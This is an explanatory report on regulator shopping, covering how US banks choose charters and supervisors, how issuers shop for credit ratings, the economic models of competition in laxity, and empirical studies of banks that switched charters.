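# Regulator shopping and competition among overseers for the business of the regulated

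## How firms come to choose their own overseers

Regulator shopping is the practice of choosing or changing one's regulator to get more lenient treatment. It can happen wherever several bodies have the authority to judge a firm and the firm has a say in which one does. American banks are a much-studied case. Each bank picks the licence it operates under, and the licence determines who examines it. Outside banking, companies that sell bonds pick the agencies that rate them, companies hire their own auditors, and AI developers often pick the outside organisations that test their models. In this report, "overseer" means any body that judges a firm or a system so that others can rely on the judgment.

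An overseer that lives on fees from the firms it judges has a reason to go easy on them, and when several overseers want the same firms, each has a reason to go a little easier than its rivals. This is usually called competition in laxity, a phrase that goes back to Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve in the 1970s. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, quotes Burns's 1974 remark about the "well-understood fact that regulatory agencies are sometimes played off against one another." There are also respectable arguments for letting banks choose. Mullin (2019), in *Shopping for Bank Regulators*, reports the view that regulators who can lose banks will keep their fees down and cut needless paperwork. Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, adds that examiners tend to block sensible changes at a bank because they are blamed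 for failures but get no credit for successes, and that a bank with a choice of regulator can get away from such examiners.

### Charters, supervisors and fees

A bank's charter is its licence to operate. Congress began to offer national charters in 1863, largely to help finance the Civil War, and set up the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to grant them. Many banks thought the national standards too strict and kept their state charters. Congress responded in 1865 with a 10 percent tax on notes issued by state banks, which led most of them to switch to national charters. Within a few decades the tax lost its effect, as customers moved to untaxed checking accounts, and state charters became common again. Mullin recounts this history, in which the choice of supervisor was an issue from the first years of the system.

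The Federal Reserve (founded in 1913) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or FDIC (1933), joined the existing agencies without replacing any. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) alone supervises and examines national banks. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors: its state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve, if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, or the FDIC, if it has not. Economists call this the dual banking system. Firms could also choose a federal charter for thrifts, which are savings institutions that lend mainly to home buyers. From 1989 until 2011, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) granted these charters and supervised the thrifts that held them. It attracted firms such as the mortgage lender Countrywide, which left the OCC for the OTS in 2007. Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the OCC now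 supervises federal thrifts.

| Charter | Who supervises the bank | Who charges it for supervision |
|---|---|---|
| National | OCC | OCC |
| State, member of the Federal Reserve System | State banking department and Federal Reserve | State department, in most states |
| State, not a member | State banking department and FDIC | State department, in most states |
| Federal thrift (until 2011) | OTS | OTS |

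The two supervisors of a state bank commonly take turns examining it. Under the Federal Reserve's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), the state agency may conduct every other examination of an eligible member bank. The alternation matters for research because the schedule, rather than the bank's choice, determines which supervisor examines the bank in a given year.

Most of the suspicion comes from the last column of the table. Fees from banks pay for almost all of the OCC's budget, according to Rezende, and fees were the main income of the OTS. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge commercial banks for examinations. Rosen lists the FDIC among the agencies that charge, but Blair and Kushmeider were economists at the FDIC and Rezende agrees with them, so their account is probably right. Blair and Kushmeider (2006) point out in *Challenges to the Dual Banking System*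 that a state charter is usually cheaper than a national one for a bank of the same size, because the two federal agencies bear a large part of the cost of supervising state banks. The OCC (2001), which stood to lose banks to state charters, complained that this subsidy gave them a financial reason to leave the national charter.

A single large bank can supply a significant share of a regulator's budget. Rosen reports that the OCC lost fees worth 2 percent of its budget when Chase Manhattan took a state charter after its merger with Chemical Bank in 1995, and that New York's banking department lost 27 percent of its revenue when the successor bank returned to a national charter in 2004. Under the OCC's *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2025), a bank that leaves in the first three months of a half-year gets back half of that half-year's fee. Agencies compete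 openly on price. Tennessee and Texas advertise lower costs, and the OCC cut its fees in 2019. In September 2025 the OCC (2025) cut its general rates again, by 30 percent on a bank's assets up to $40 billion and by 22 percent above that, though lower fees are not evidence of lower standards. Agencies that lose banks, including the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, also lose authority.

A healthy bank can change regulators fairly easily. It needs the approval of the new chartering authority but not of the one it is leaving. In 2009 the federal agencies put in writing their expectation that the new authority would refuse a bank that it considers unsound or that has a serious enforcement action pending, and that a converting bank would keep its existing rating. Congress wrote similar limits on conversions into the Dodd-Frank Act. Rosen counted 2,298 changes of primary federal regulator between 1977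 and 2003, by a little over a tenth of all banks. A third of these changes followed mergers, where two banks with different supervisors had to settle on one. Managers who explain a switch usually mention new powers (selling insurance, for instance), lower compliance costs or easier expansion across state lines. Some of them may be hiding less flattering motives, but a change of charter is not in itself regulator shopping.

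### What a CAMELS rating is worth to a bank

Examiners give each bank a CAMELS rating, which covers capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They score each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and give the bank a composite score on the same scale. A composite of 1 or 2 counts as sound. All the agencies use the same system, so in principle a bank should get the same scores from any of them.

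In practice, much of a bank's rating depends on judgement, which leaves honest examiners plenty of room to disagree. The current rules direct examiners to give "special consideration" to management, the component hardest to assess from a balance sheet. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) reports that management has weighed more than any other component in composite ratings, particularly in recent years. The notice proposes to drop the special consideration and to tie poor ratings more closely to material financial risk. For years, bank agencies also took action against "unsafe or unsound" practices without any regulatory definition of the phrase, as the National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* explains. The OCC and the FDIC adopted a definition only in August 2026, and it sets no numerical thresholds for words such as "likely" and "material".

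The downgrade from 2 to 3 is the one that hurts, partly because examinations become more frequent. Under the schedule in the Kansas City Fed's *How Will I Be Supervised?*, which covers state banks in the Federal Reserve System, a small, well-capitalised bank rated 1 or 2 has a full examination every 18 months, and the state can often conduct alternate ones. The size limit for this treatment rose from $3 billion to $6 billion of assets in September 2026, under a rule announced in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026). A bank rated 3 has a full examination every 12 months, always with the Federal Reserve taking part, and a further targeted one each year if its condition is getting worse. A bank rated 4 or 5 has two examinations a year.

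The OCC also adds a surcharge to its fees, of 50 percent for a bank rated 3 and 100 percent for a bank rated 4 or 5, to cover the extra work. A bank that owes $100,000 for a half-year at a rating of 2 would owe $150,000 at a 3. A downgrade therefore brings the OCC more money if the bank stays, but it also gives the bank one more reason to switch regulators.

Supervisory action is the heavier consequence of a poor rating. According to Rezende, regulators usually take informal action when a bank's rating reaches 3 and formal action, which is more severe, at 4 or 5. They may, for example, require the bank to raise more capital. The composite and management ratings also affect whether a bank counts as "well managed", a status that allows some kinds of expansion without prior approval. The Federal Register notice cites 2017 work by Kupiec and colleagues in which downgraded banks later had substantially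 lower loan growth, after the researchers tried to control for other causes.

Depositors and investors cannot see a bank's CAMELS rating, which is confidential, and the bank generally cannot contest it in public, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) notes. A bank therefore cannot advertise a good rating to customers. The benefit of a 2 is lighter treatment by the agencies.

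### Ratings that the seller pays for

Credit ratings, by contrast, are meant for investors to see. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and its rating is an agency's opinion of how likely they are to get their money back, on a scale of letters with AAA at the top. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's once made their money by selling subscriptions to investors. In the early 1970s they began to charge the issuer, the company or government that sells the bond, and this issuer-pays arrangement has dominated the business since.

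The issuer, or the investment bank that arranges the sale, approaches one or more agencies and gives them its accounts or, for a mortgage-backed security, data on the loans. Analysts review the material and a committee decides the rating. The issuer typically learns the likely result before the public does, and for complex securities this can happen while the deal is still being designed. The issuer can then accept the rating, supply more information and argue, or change the deal, for instance by enlarging the cushion that absorbs losses before the top-rated slice suffers any. It can also drop the agency, which then commonly publishes nothing and collects little or none of its fee, and investors may never learn that the agency had a lower opinion.

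Rating shopping means collecting several ratings and publishing only the favourable ones. It can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose that each of three agencies is equally likely to rate a bond one notch too high, correctly, or one notch too low, and that their mistakes are independent. Any single rating is right on average, but the best of the three is too high whenever at least one agency errs upward, which has a probability of 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent. An issuer that publishes only the best rating will therefore usually overstate the bond's quality. In rating catering, by contrast, the agency raises its own rating to win or keep the client.

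A bank has only one composite rating in force at a time, and it comes from supervisors who already have authority over the bank. The bank can't get several ratings and choose among them, and to get away from its supervisors it has to change its charter.

### One better rating, four explanations

A hypothetical bank, Millbrook, holds a national charter and has a rating of 3 from the OCC. It converts to a state charter, and at the next examination its new supervisors give it a 2. A researcher with access to the files would see little more than this, and at least four quite different explanations would fit.

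Millbrook may have shopped between overseers who both rate banks honestly. Suppose Millbrook has many loans on office buildings, and OCC examiners worry more about such loans than the state's examiners do. The state gives a rating of 2 to every bank with a loan book like Millbrook's, including banks it has supervised for thirty years. Millbrook's managers know this and switch to state supervision. Over time, banks with many office loans will gather under the supervisor least worried about those loans, even though neither supervisor has lowered its standards.

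Catering requires an overseer that will relax its standards to win or keep a bank. In this version, the state's examiners share the OCC's view of office loans and would give a 3 to a bank like Millbrook that had been with them for years. They give Millbrook a 2 because the department wants its fees. The sign of catering to newcomers is that they get better ratings than equally sound banks the overseer already supervises. But catering can also happen without a switch. If Millbrook only hints to the OCC that it might leave, and the OCC's examiners settle on a 2 to keep it, the records show no conversion. A study comparing banks that switched with banks that stayed would count Millbrook among those that stayed and understate the problem.

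A bank's rating may also improve after it switches regulators simply because overseers are inconsistent. Suppose Millbrook converts to a state charter because it has merged with a state-chartered neighbour, and its managers never considered the rating. The state's examiners read every bank's loan files a little more leniently than the OCC's do. The improvement may even be chance, if a borderline bank drew a strict team one year and a milder one the next. Regulator shopping depends on steady differences in leniency, but those differences exist whether or not any bank acts on them.

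The last explanation is the selection effect, which requires no difference between the overseers. In this version, Millbrook spent the year before its conversion selling bad loans and raising capital, and the OCC would also have given it a 2 had it stayed. The state accepted Millbrook because it was recovering and turned down a weaker applicant, as regulators are supposed to. Anyone who compares switchers with stayers will then find that switchers' ratings improve more, even though no examiner was lenient.

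Selection can also make a supervisor look laxer than it is. Banks that see trouble coming have the most reason to leave a strict supervisor. If many do, their new supervisor takes on banks that were already more likely to fail, and it may seem responsible for failures it did not cause. Because selection can make overseers look either laxer or stricter than they are, a researcher cannot correct for it by simply assuming one direction.

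Researchers could tell these explanations apart only if they knew what rating the old overseer would have given on the same day, and nobody records that. Comparing banks with similar balance sheets helps only partly. CAMELS ratings contain information that the public accounts lack, according to the Federal Register notice, and managers choose their charter knowing things about their bank that no data set holds. Confidentiality also limits who can study the question. Much of the research comes from economists inside the agencies, who can see the ratings but also work for one of the competing overseers.

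Researchers have looked for situations in which something other than a bank's health determines who judges it. Fee schedules are one, since they change the cost of a charter for reasons that need not reflect a bank's soundness. Alternating examinations are another. State and federal examiners take turns examining the same bank, so a regular gap between their ratings points to the examiners. This design can measure inconsistency well, but it cannot show what banks do when they are free to choose, because it removes the choice. For bonds, researchers can compare two agencies' ratings of the same security with each other and with later defaults. Case histories such as that of the OTS lack a comparison group, but internal papers and official inquiries can provide evidence of motive, which statistics rarely do. The most direct approach is to have someone other than the firm pick the assessor or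 pay the fee. If an experimenter makes that change for a randomly chosen group of firms, selection can no longer explain a difference in verdicts between those firms and the rest.

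## What economic models predict when overseers compete

The standard argument for letting firms choose their overseer comes from a 1956 model of towns by the economist Charles Tiebout. In the model, households can move freely between communities that offer different mixes of services and taxes. A family that cares about schools moves to a town that spends money on them, and a couple that would rather pay less tax lives somewhere else. Tiebout showed that under certain conditions people sort themselves so that each gets the mix that suits them best. *Do Regulators Search for the Quiet Life?* (Rosen, 2001) describes how later writers extended this argument to the regulation of securities, competition and the environment, and applies it to banks. A bank that specialises in farm loans, for example, might choose the agency whose examiners know farming.

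Kenneth Scott, a law professor at Stanford, defended the dual banking system on similar grounds in 1977. He argued that a bank's ability to leave limits what an overbearing regulator can do to it, and that having several agencies lets each specialise. Arthur Burns had taken the opposite view in 1974, warning of competition in laxity. He feared that agencies would attract banks by letting them take more risk without a matching increase in return.

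Tiebout's result requires that moving be free and that one community's choices not harm another. As an example of such harm, Rosen cites Britain, which for years left its power stations' sulphur emissions uncontrolled because the wind carried most of them to continental Europe. He thinks such harm is a minor problem in banking. He may be right about harm that crosses borders, but a bank failure also hurts people who had no say in the choice of supervisor. The FDIC pays insured depositors whichever agency examined the bank, so a state banking department or the OCC can collect a risky bank's fees while the insurance fund bears most of the loss if it fails.

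Tiebout's households live with the services they pick, but a bank's charter is picked by its managers, and what suits them may not suit its shareholders. Rosen finds signs of this in research on American company law, where each state writes rules for the companies incorporated there. Share prices stay level or rise slightly when a company reincorporates in another state, so shareholders do not seem to lose from having the choice. But share prices fell when states made it easier for companies to resist hostile takeovers. Rosen infers that states try to please whoever decides where a company is incorporated, usually its managers.

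The legal scholars Henry Butler and Jonathan Macey argued in 1988 that state and federal bank regulators do not really compete. Federal agencies impose many of their rules on state banks directly and others as a condition of federal deposit insurance. If the rules are nearly the same everywhere, the benefits Scott described and the dangers Burns warned of should both be small. This objection is good against claims about written rules but weaker against claims about examinations, because two agencies can apply identical rules and still rate the same bank differently.

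Regulators can compete even when banks cannot switch between them and fees play no role. In a 2006 model by Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez, banks from two countries compete for the same borrowers, and each country's regulator sets the minimum capital for its own banks. The regulators care about both the soundness and the profits of those banks. A higher minimum makes a country's banks safer, but it also causes them to lose business to foreign rivals. Each regulator therefore sets a lower minimum than the two would choose together. A joint regulator would solve this problem, but it would apply one rule to countries with different needs, so similar countries are more likely to accept one.

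### Shopping among honest raters

Most of the formal work on shopping concerns credit ratings. A seller can mislead buyers even with honest ratings, and how far depends on how many raters it asks and whether buyers know that number. Suppose a product has a true quality of 0. Each rater sees this quality plus an error drawn from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and passes the product if the result is above 1. A single rater fails the product with a probability of 0.8413, and so wrongly passes it about 16 percent of the time. If the seller asks three raters whose errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8413³, or about 40 percent. With five raters, it is 1 − 0.8413⁵, or about 58 percent.

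Buyers see a pass and want to know whether the product is good. Suppose half of all products have a quality of 0 and half have a quality of 2, and only those with a quality of 2 deserve a pass. Every seller asks the same number of raters and displays one pass if it gets any.

| Raters asked | Poor product gets a pass | Good product gets a pass | Chance that a product with a pass is good |
|---|---|---|---|
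| 1 | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | 40% | 99.6% | 71% |
| 5 | 58% | over 99.9% | 63% |

A buyer who knows how many raters the seller asked can use the right row and pay less for a pass from a seller who asked five. If the raters give scores, the buyer can also raise the pass mark. The poor product's chance of success falls back to 16 percent if the buyer requires the best of three scores to be above 1.59, or the best of five to be above 1.83. Buyers learn more if they also know that the seller would have displayed every pass. If the seller asked three raters and displays one pass, the other two raters failed the product, and the chance that it is good is only 16 percent.

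A buyer who doesn't know how many raters the seller asked can make none of these corrections. Suppose half of the sellers ask one rater and half ask three. A buyer who knows this, but can't tell which seller is which, should estimate a 77 percent chance that a product with a pass is good. This estimate is correct on average, but too low for the sellers who asked one rater (84 percent) and too high for those who asked three (71 percent). Sellers who don't shop therefore get less than their products are worth, which gives them a reason to start shopping.

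The example exaggerates the gain from shopping if raters tend to make the same mistakes, as they often will when they use the same data and similar methods. If their errors were identical, the poor product's chance of passing would still be 16 percent even if the seller asked a hundred raters.

### Complex products and hidden ratings

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp used this mechanism in 2009 to explain how ratings could become inflated without any agency lowering its standards. In their model, agencies report honestly, issuers see several ratings before choosing which to publish, and investors do not account for the ratings they never see. An issuer has some reason to publish every rating, because investors pay more for a security when they are less uncertain about it. Agencies nearly agree about a simple security, so hiding a rating gains the issuer little. They disagree more when a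 security is complex, and the highest rating then tends to be further above the truth.

The same thing happens in the worked example when the size of the raters' errors changes. With errors half as large, a single rater passes the poor product 2 percent of the time, and at least one of three raters passes it 7 percent of the time. With errors twice as large, these figures are 31 and 67 percent. Issuers who move from simple securities to complex ones will therefore publish more inflated ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp concluded that more competition among agencies would make this inflation worse.

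They assume rather gullible investors, though, whereas professional investors know that issuers shop and might discount ratings accordingly. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) therefore assumes that investors are fully rational. The issuer buys ratings one at a time and decides which to disclose. If investors know that a rating exists, the issuer has to publish it, because investors will take silence as bad news. An issuer with a mediocre rating publishes it so that investors do not mistake it for a bad one. An issuer with a slightly worse rating then has the same reason to publish, and so on down the scale.

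This chain breaks when investors cannot see which agencies the issuer has contacted. An issuer with one published rating may have bought only one, or it may be hiding another. The investors in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model pay less to allow for this, so issuers do not fool them on average. But shopping still makes the ratings less informative, and investors make worse decisions about which projects to fund. The buyer who settles on 77 percent in the worked example is in much the same position. The remedy in this model is to let investors know which ratings exist.

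### Agencies that can inflate their own ratings

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, combined shopping with rating catering. In their model, a bond is equally likely to be good or bad. Good bonds never default, and bad ones default with probability p. An agency receives a private signal about the bond, which is correct with probability e. It then proposes a rating, and the issuer pays the fee only if it decides to publish that rating. Some investors are sophisticated and understand the agency's incentives. Others take ratings at face value, as might pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how their investments perform. Investors buy two units of a bond they believe to be good, and otherwise only one.

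No issuer will pay to publish a bad rating, so an agency with a bad signal can earn a fee only by calling the bond good. If the bond later defaults, investors discover that the agency misled them and ignore its ratings from then on, so the agency loses future profits worth ρ. After a bad signal, the bond is bad with probability e, and a bad bond defaults with probability p. The expected cost of inflating the rating is therefore e × p × ρ, and the agency inflates whenever its fee is higher.

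Suppose the signal is correct 80 percent of the time, 25 percent of bad bonds default, and the agency's future profits are worth $10 million. The expected cost of a false rating is 0.8 × 0.25 × $10 million, or $2 million, so a $1 million fee is not worth the risk. In a boom, when perhaps only 10 percent of bad bonds default, the expected cost falls to $800,000, which is less than the fee.

The fee itself depends on how many investors are trusting. An agency that always reports "good" tells sophisticated investors nothing, so only trusting investors will pay more because of its rating. If α is the trusting share of investors, V₁ the price per unit they will pay for a bond rated good, and V₀ the price anyone will pay for an unrated bond, then the most an issuer will pay for an inflated rating is 2αV₁ − V₀. This is what it earns by selling two units to each trusting investor, less what it could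 have earned by selling one unit to everybody. A single agency will inflate its ratings if

2αV₁ − V₀ > e × p × ρ.

Rating inflation is more likely when investors are more trusting and when the loss of future profits is smaller. A more accurate signal could make inflation more or less likely, because trusting investors will pay more for the rating, but a false rating is also more likely to end in a default.

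Bolton and colleagues show that adding a second rating agency does harm if both agencies are honest and enough investors are trusting, even though two signals contain more information than one. With one honest agency, the issuer doesn't publish a bad rating, and trusting investors treat the bond as unrated, which does no great damage. If there are two honest agencies and each is correct with probability e, their signals disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 32 percent when e is 80 percent. Conflicting signals cancel out, so investors who saw both would buy one unit each. But the issuer publishes only the good rating and raises the price, so trusting investors buy two units and sophisticated investors buy none. The information in the second rating is wasted, and the total gain to everyone in the market is lower than with one honest agency.

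If rating agencies inflate every rating, having two agencies is no different from having one. Investors would be better off with none, because trusting investors buy too much and sophisticated ones stay away.

Competition can still help by making agencies honest, since two honest agencies are better than one that inflates its ratings. A second good rating adds less to a bond's price than the first, so neither of two competitors can charge as much as a monopolist, and each has less to gain from a false rating. But each also has less future profit to lose. Bolton and colleagues find that competition helps only where few investors are trusting and the second rating adds little information. Even this exception disappears in a two-period version of their model, where an agency that loses its reputation loses only the next period's fees. Competition then reduces the gain from a false rating and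 the future fees at risk in the same proportion, so adding a second agency never makes a dishonest market honest.

These results do not apply to every market in which sellers also give advice. In an earlier model by the same three economists, banks recommend their own products to customers, and competition makes them more honest because each wants to stand out from its rivals. Rating agencies have less need to stand out, since an issuer can buy ratings from both agencies. The ratings model is also deliberately simple, with only two grades and investors who always find out after a default whether the agency lied. Bolton and colleagues admit that the last assumption is somewhat extreme. If investors often couldn't tell a lie from an honest mistake, agencies would expect to lose less by lying and would inflate ratings more.

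The distinction between shopping and catering matters most for reform. If issuers pay before they learn the rating, an agency no longer gains by inflating it, but the issuer can still hide a bad rating. Publishing every rating that an issuer has bought would prevent this. In the model, the two measures together give the best possible outcome, and so does requiring every issuer to buy a rating from both agencies. But an agency paid in advance has little reason to work hard, so Bolton and colleagues think someone would also have to check the quality of the agencies' methods.

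An accurate, honest agency doesn't remove every problem either. In a version of the model by Bolton and colleagues, an issuer whose security has received a bad rating can split it into a safer part and a riskier part. The issuer keeps the riskier part and moves just enough of the risk into it for the safer part to get a good rating. Trusting investors then buy more than they should, although the rating is correct by the agency's standard. This version assumes that all investors are trusting and that the agencies make no mistakes. The loss is the same with one agency as with two.

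### Whether reputation is enough

Rating agencies defend themselves by arguing that their reputation is worth more to them than any one fee. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, examined this defence in a model of a single agency whose reputation rises and falls with its record. They found that reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products, because an agency with plenty of other business has a lot to lose if investors stop believing it.

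If complex products are a major source of the agency's income, there is always some chance that it will be too lax, and it is certain to inflate ratings once its reputation is good enough. Bolton and colleagues note that this can produce a cycle in which the agency rates accurately to build its reputation, then uses that reputation to collect fees for inflated ratings. An agency's good record would then be poor evidence that its next rating is accurate.

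In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley (2014) challenge the common view that the move to issuer-pays compromised ratings. In their model, concern for reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments of credit risk. Theory alone cannot settle the disagreement, because whether reputation keeps agencies honest depends on how much future business they expect and how soon investors discover their mistakes. In the two-period model of Bolton and colleagues, agencies are honest in the first period only if they give the second period's profits more weight than the first's. This is plausible at the start of a boom in new securities but much less so near its end. Reputation also works less well for a new type of security, because investors have few past defaults by which to judge the ratings.

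Economists also disagree about how competition affects reputation. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, weighed reputation against fees and found that competing agencies inflate their ratings more than a monopolist does. In the two-period model of Bolton and colleagues, competition does harm by letting issuers shop for ratings and doesn't change whether agencies inflate them. Making issuers publish all their ratings would target the harm in that model, but regulators would still have to worry about inflated ratings if Camanho and colleagues are right.

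### Predictions that could separate the models

If shopping is the main problem, an agency's published ratings should be too high on average, even though its ratings are about right once those that issuers rejected are included. Securities with only one published rating should do worse than those with several, because the missing ratings were probably bad. The effect should be strongest for complex securities. If catering is the main problem, the agency's adjustments should raise ratings above what its own methods imply, and Bolton and colleagues expect the largest increases for big or regular clients.

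Corporate bonds can help separate shopping from catering, because Standard & Poor's and Moody's rate almost all of them. Issuers have little room to shop between those two agencies, so if the agencies' ratings rise when a third gains market share, catering is the more likely reason.

Bond prices can help test how trusting investors are. Bonds with inflated ratings should sell for too much if Skreta and Veldkamp are right about investors, whereas Sangiorgi and Spatt's model implies that investors should demand a higher return on them. Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, reports such a higher return for corporate bonds. The models also differ on when ratings inflation should occur. Skreta and Veldkamp's model implies that it should rise and fall with the complexity of securities, while Bolton and colleagues expect it to rise in booms. In the model of Mathis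 and colleagues, it depends on the share of an agency's income that comes from complex products.

Rosen predicts how a bank's risk and return should change after it switches regulators, depending on why it switched. One possible motive is to cut costs. The direct cost of supervision is usually below $4 per $10,000 of a bank's assets, but Rosen cites estimates that regulation costs banks a total of 2 to 6 percentage points of return on equity. Even a modest difference in cost between agencies could therefore make switching worthwhile.

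| Reason for the switch | Risk afterwards | Return afterwards | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper supervision | Unchanged | Higher | No change in the kinds of loans the bank makes |
| A regulator that suits the bank's new strategy | May change | Better for the risk taken | Changes differ according to the agency the bank joins |
| Laxer supervision | Higher | No higher | May appear at only one or two agencies |
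| Escape from examiners who dislike change | Higher or lower | Better for the risk taken | Banks that are changing their loans switch more often |
| Escape from examiners who are too cautious | Higher | Higher | |
| Managers who want to hide risks from an examiner who knows the bank | Higher | No higher | More common when banking is in decline |

Laxer supervision and managers with something to hide have almost the same observable effects. Rosen suggests telling them apart by period, since American banking was in decline in the 1980s and managers then had more reason to gamble with their banks to save their jobs. Returns can also mislead about whether extra risk was worth taking, because a bank that makes riskier loans earns more interest until borrowers stop paying. For several good years, a bank that had moved to a lax regulator could look like one that had left an overcautious one.

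## What happened to banks that switched charters

The economist Richard Rosen tested these predictions on American banks several times, and his findings became more favourable to switching as he used later data. In *Regulatory competition*, Rosen (1997) found that banks that switched charters between 1980 and 1993 did worse than similar banks that did not, according to the summary in American Banker's *Research Scan*. He suspected that managers wanted examiners who did not know the bank, so that they could hide bad news or take excessive risks at the shareholders' expense.

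By 2001 Rosen had studied 1,522 switches made between 1983 and 1999 and reached nearly the opposite view. He left out earlier years because reserve requirements (the funds a bank must hold against its deposits) had once depended on membership of the Federal Reserve System. Congress ended that difference in 1980, and some banks probably switched around then for reasons unrelated to examiners. In the later sample, return on equity (profit as a percentage of the owners' capital) rose from 9.98 percent in the year before a switch to 11.43 percent in the year after, and the share of loans with overdue payments fell. If agencies had been competing to be lax, banks that switched should have become riskier without becoming more profitable.

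### Specialists and the quiet life

*Is Three a Crowd?* (Rosen 2003) suggests that one reason switching might help a bank is that regulators specialise. Rosen's 2001 paper found that banks with growing consumer lending tended to move to the OCC, banks adding commercial loans to the Federal Reserve, and banks adding construction loans to the FDIC. Each agency's existing banks also tended towards the same kind of lending. Tiebout's model predicts this sorting, but laxity could produce it too. An agency would attract banks that lend to builders if its examiners understood construction lending, but also if they worried too little about it. Rosen therefore looked at how banks performed after switching. Returns rose at banks that left the OCC or the Federal Reserve. Returns did not change at banks that left the FDIC, though those banks had fewer bad loans afterwards.

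The other reason, which Rosen calls the quiet-life hypothesis, is that a switch frees a bank from examiners who discourage any change, even a cautious one, because change makes more work for them.

To test this, Rosen sorted each bank's loans into seven types and added up how much each type's share had changed over two years. A bank that shifted 10 percent of its lending from consumers to builders would score 20, because two shares each moved by 10 points. The quarter of banks whose loan mix changed most had about 30 percent higher odds of switching than the middle half, while the quarter whose mix changed least had about 30 percent lower odds. Banks also switched more often after a sharp change in risk in either direction. This counts against the idea that they were mainly looking for laxity, since a bank that is cutting its risk has little need of a lenient examiner.

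This evidence is indirect, though, because Rosen had no record of any examiner obstructing a bank. New managers might well change both a bank's lending and its regulator for reasons unrelated to the old examiners. His two-year window also includes the year of the switch, so some of the change in lending may have come after the bank had switched.

### Good years and bad years

In his 2005 article, Rosen extended the data to cover 1977 to 2003. He left recently merged banks out of his main analysis because the cost of combining two banks can depress profits for years. He split the remaining switches at the end of 1991 and found that the gain in returns came entirely from the later ones. The table gives the change, in percentage points, from the year before a switch to five years after it, compared with similar banks that did not switch.

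| | Switched 1977–1991 | Switched 1992–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | −0.01 | +0.21 |
| Capital as a share of assets | −0.32 | −0.63 |
| Loans written off as a share of all loans | −0.15 | +0.19 |

For a bank with $100 million of assets, 0.21 percentage points is $210,000 a year. The direct cost of supervising such a bank is usually below $40,000, so cheaper examinations cannot explain the gain. The bank must have saved on other compliance costs, found better business or taken more risk.

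Rosen doubts that risk was the explanation. Written-off loans rose at banks that switched relative to banks that did not, but he attributes this to a large fall at the banks that did not switch. His broadest accounting measure, the Sharpe ratio, improved after the later switches. He calculates it as a bank's return divided by how much that return had varied over about five years. But bank profits were at record levels in the late 1990s, so even a risky bank could have a high, steady return and therefore a good Sharpe ratio. Capital, which absorbs losses, fell about twice as far after the later switches as after the earlier ones.

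Rosen also looked at failures, and other writers have simplified his results. Rezende cites the 2005 article as finding that banks that switched after 1991 were more likely to fail. In one of Rosen's regressions, recent switchers in the later period did have roughly twice the odds of failing within five years as banks of similar size with similar accounts. Rosen thinks this comparison is unfair because the switchers' returns rose after the switch, so the regression compares them with banks that have the same high returns, which seldom fail. He considers it fairer to test whether they failed more often than their condition at the time of the switch would predict. For the later switchers, the predicted failure rate over five years was 0.30 percent and the actual rate was 0.17 percent. He concluded that competition among regulators had been beneficial.

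That test relies on very few failures. His yearly counts add up to about a thousand switches between 1992 and 2001, so a failure rate of 0.17 percent means one or two banks failed, and one or two more would have reversed the comparison. His failure data also stop in 2004, before the financial crisis could show which banks had been taking risks.

Rosen's conclusions differ mainly because the favourable ones rest mostly on data from the 1990s. Even the 2001 paper found that, in the 1980s alone, returns fell in the two years after a switch. Data on profits can't show whether the motives for switching changed as Congress and the states opened up interstate banking and holding companies reorganised their charters, or whether the same motives led to better results in better years.

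In *Charter Flips by National Banks*, Whalen (2002) tracked national banks from 1994 to 2001 and found that those with worse supervisory ratings were generally more likely to leave the OCC, though the pattern was uneven. The OCC published the study while it was losing fees to the states, which is a possible source of bias. The finding still matters for comparisons of ratings before and after a switch, because if banks with poor ratings are more likely to leave, some of them would have improved without switching.

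### Ratings before and after a switch

Rosen measured performance using banks' published accounts. Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, could also use the confidential CAMELS ratings. He studied on-site examinations between 1993 and 2012 of banks with assets of $20 million to $500 million, in 2012 dollars. He left out larger banks because a later step in his analysis relied on supervisory fees, which are too small a share of those banks' assets to affect their choice of charter. He counted a bank as a switcher if its charter at the examination differed from the one it held a year earlier.

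| Charter a year earlier and at the examination | Examinations | Rated 1 | Rated 3, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, stayed national | 18,264 | 29.6% | 11.8% |
| National, moved to state | 288 | 31.3% | 6.3% |
| State, stayed state | 67,549 | 35.8% | 13.0% |
| State, moved to national | 98 | 16.3% | 3.1% |

The contrast is sharper among banks that already had a poor rating. Among national banks rated 3, about one third of those that kept their charter got a better rating at the next examination, compared with about two thirds of those that switched to a state charter. Among state banks rated 3, about one third of those that stayed and about one half of those that switched got a better rating.

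These percentages come from few cases. Banks that had moved to a national charter received three bad ratings in 98 examinations, or 3.1 percent. They would have received about 13 if examiners had rated them as they rated state banks that stayed. Banks that had moved to a state charter received 18 bad ratings in 288 examinations, compared with an expected 34.

Rezende then compared banks in the same state and year that had similar accounts, size, merger history and previous rating. For a typical national bank, switching to a state charter was associated with a drop in the chance of a bad rating from 12 percent to 5 percent. For a typical state bank, switching to a national charter was associated with a drop from 13 percent to 4 percent.

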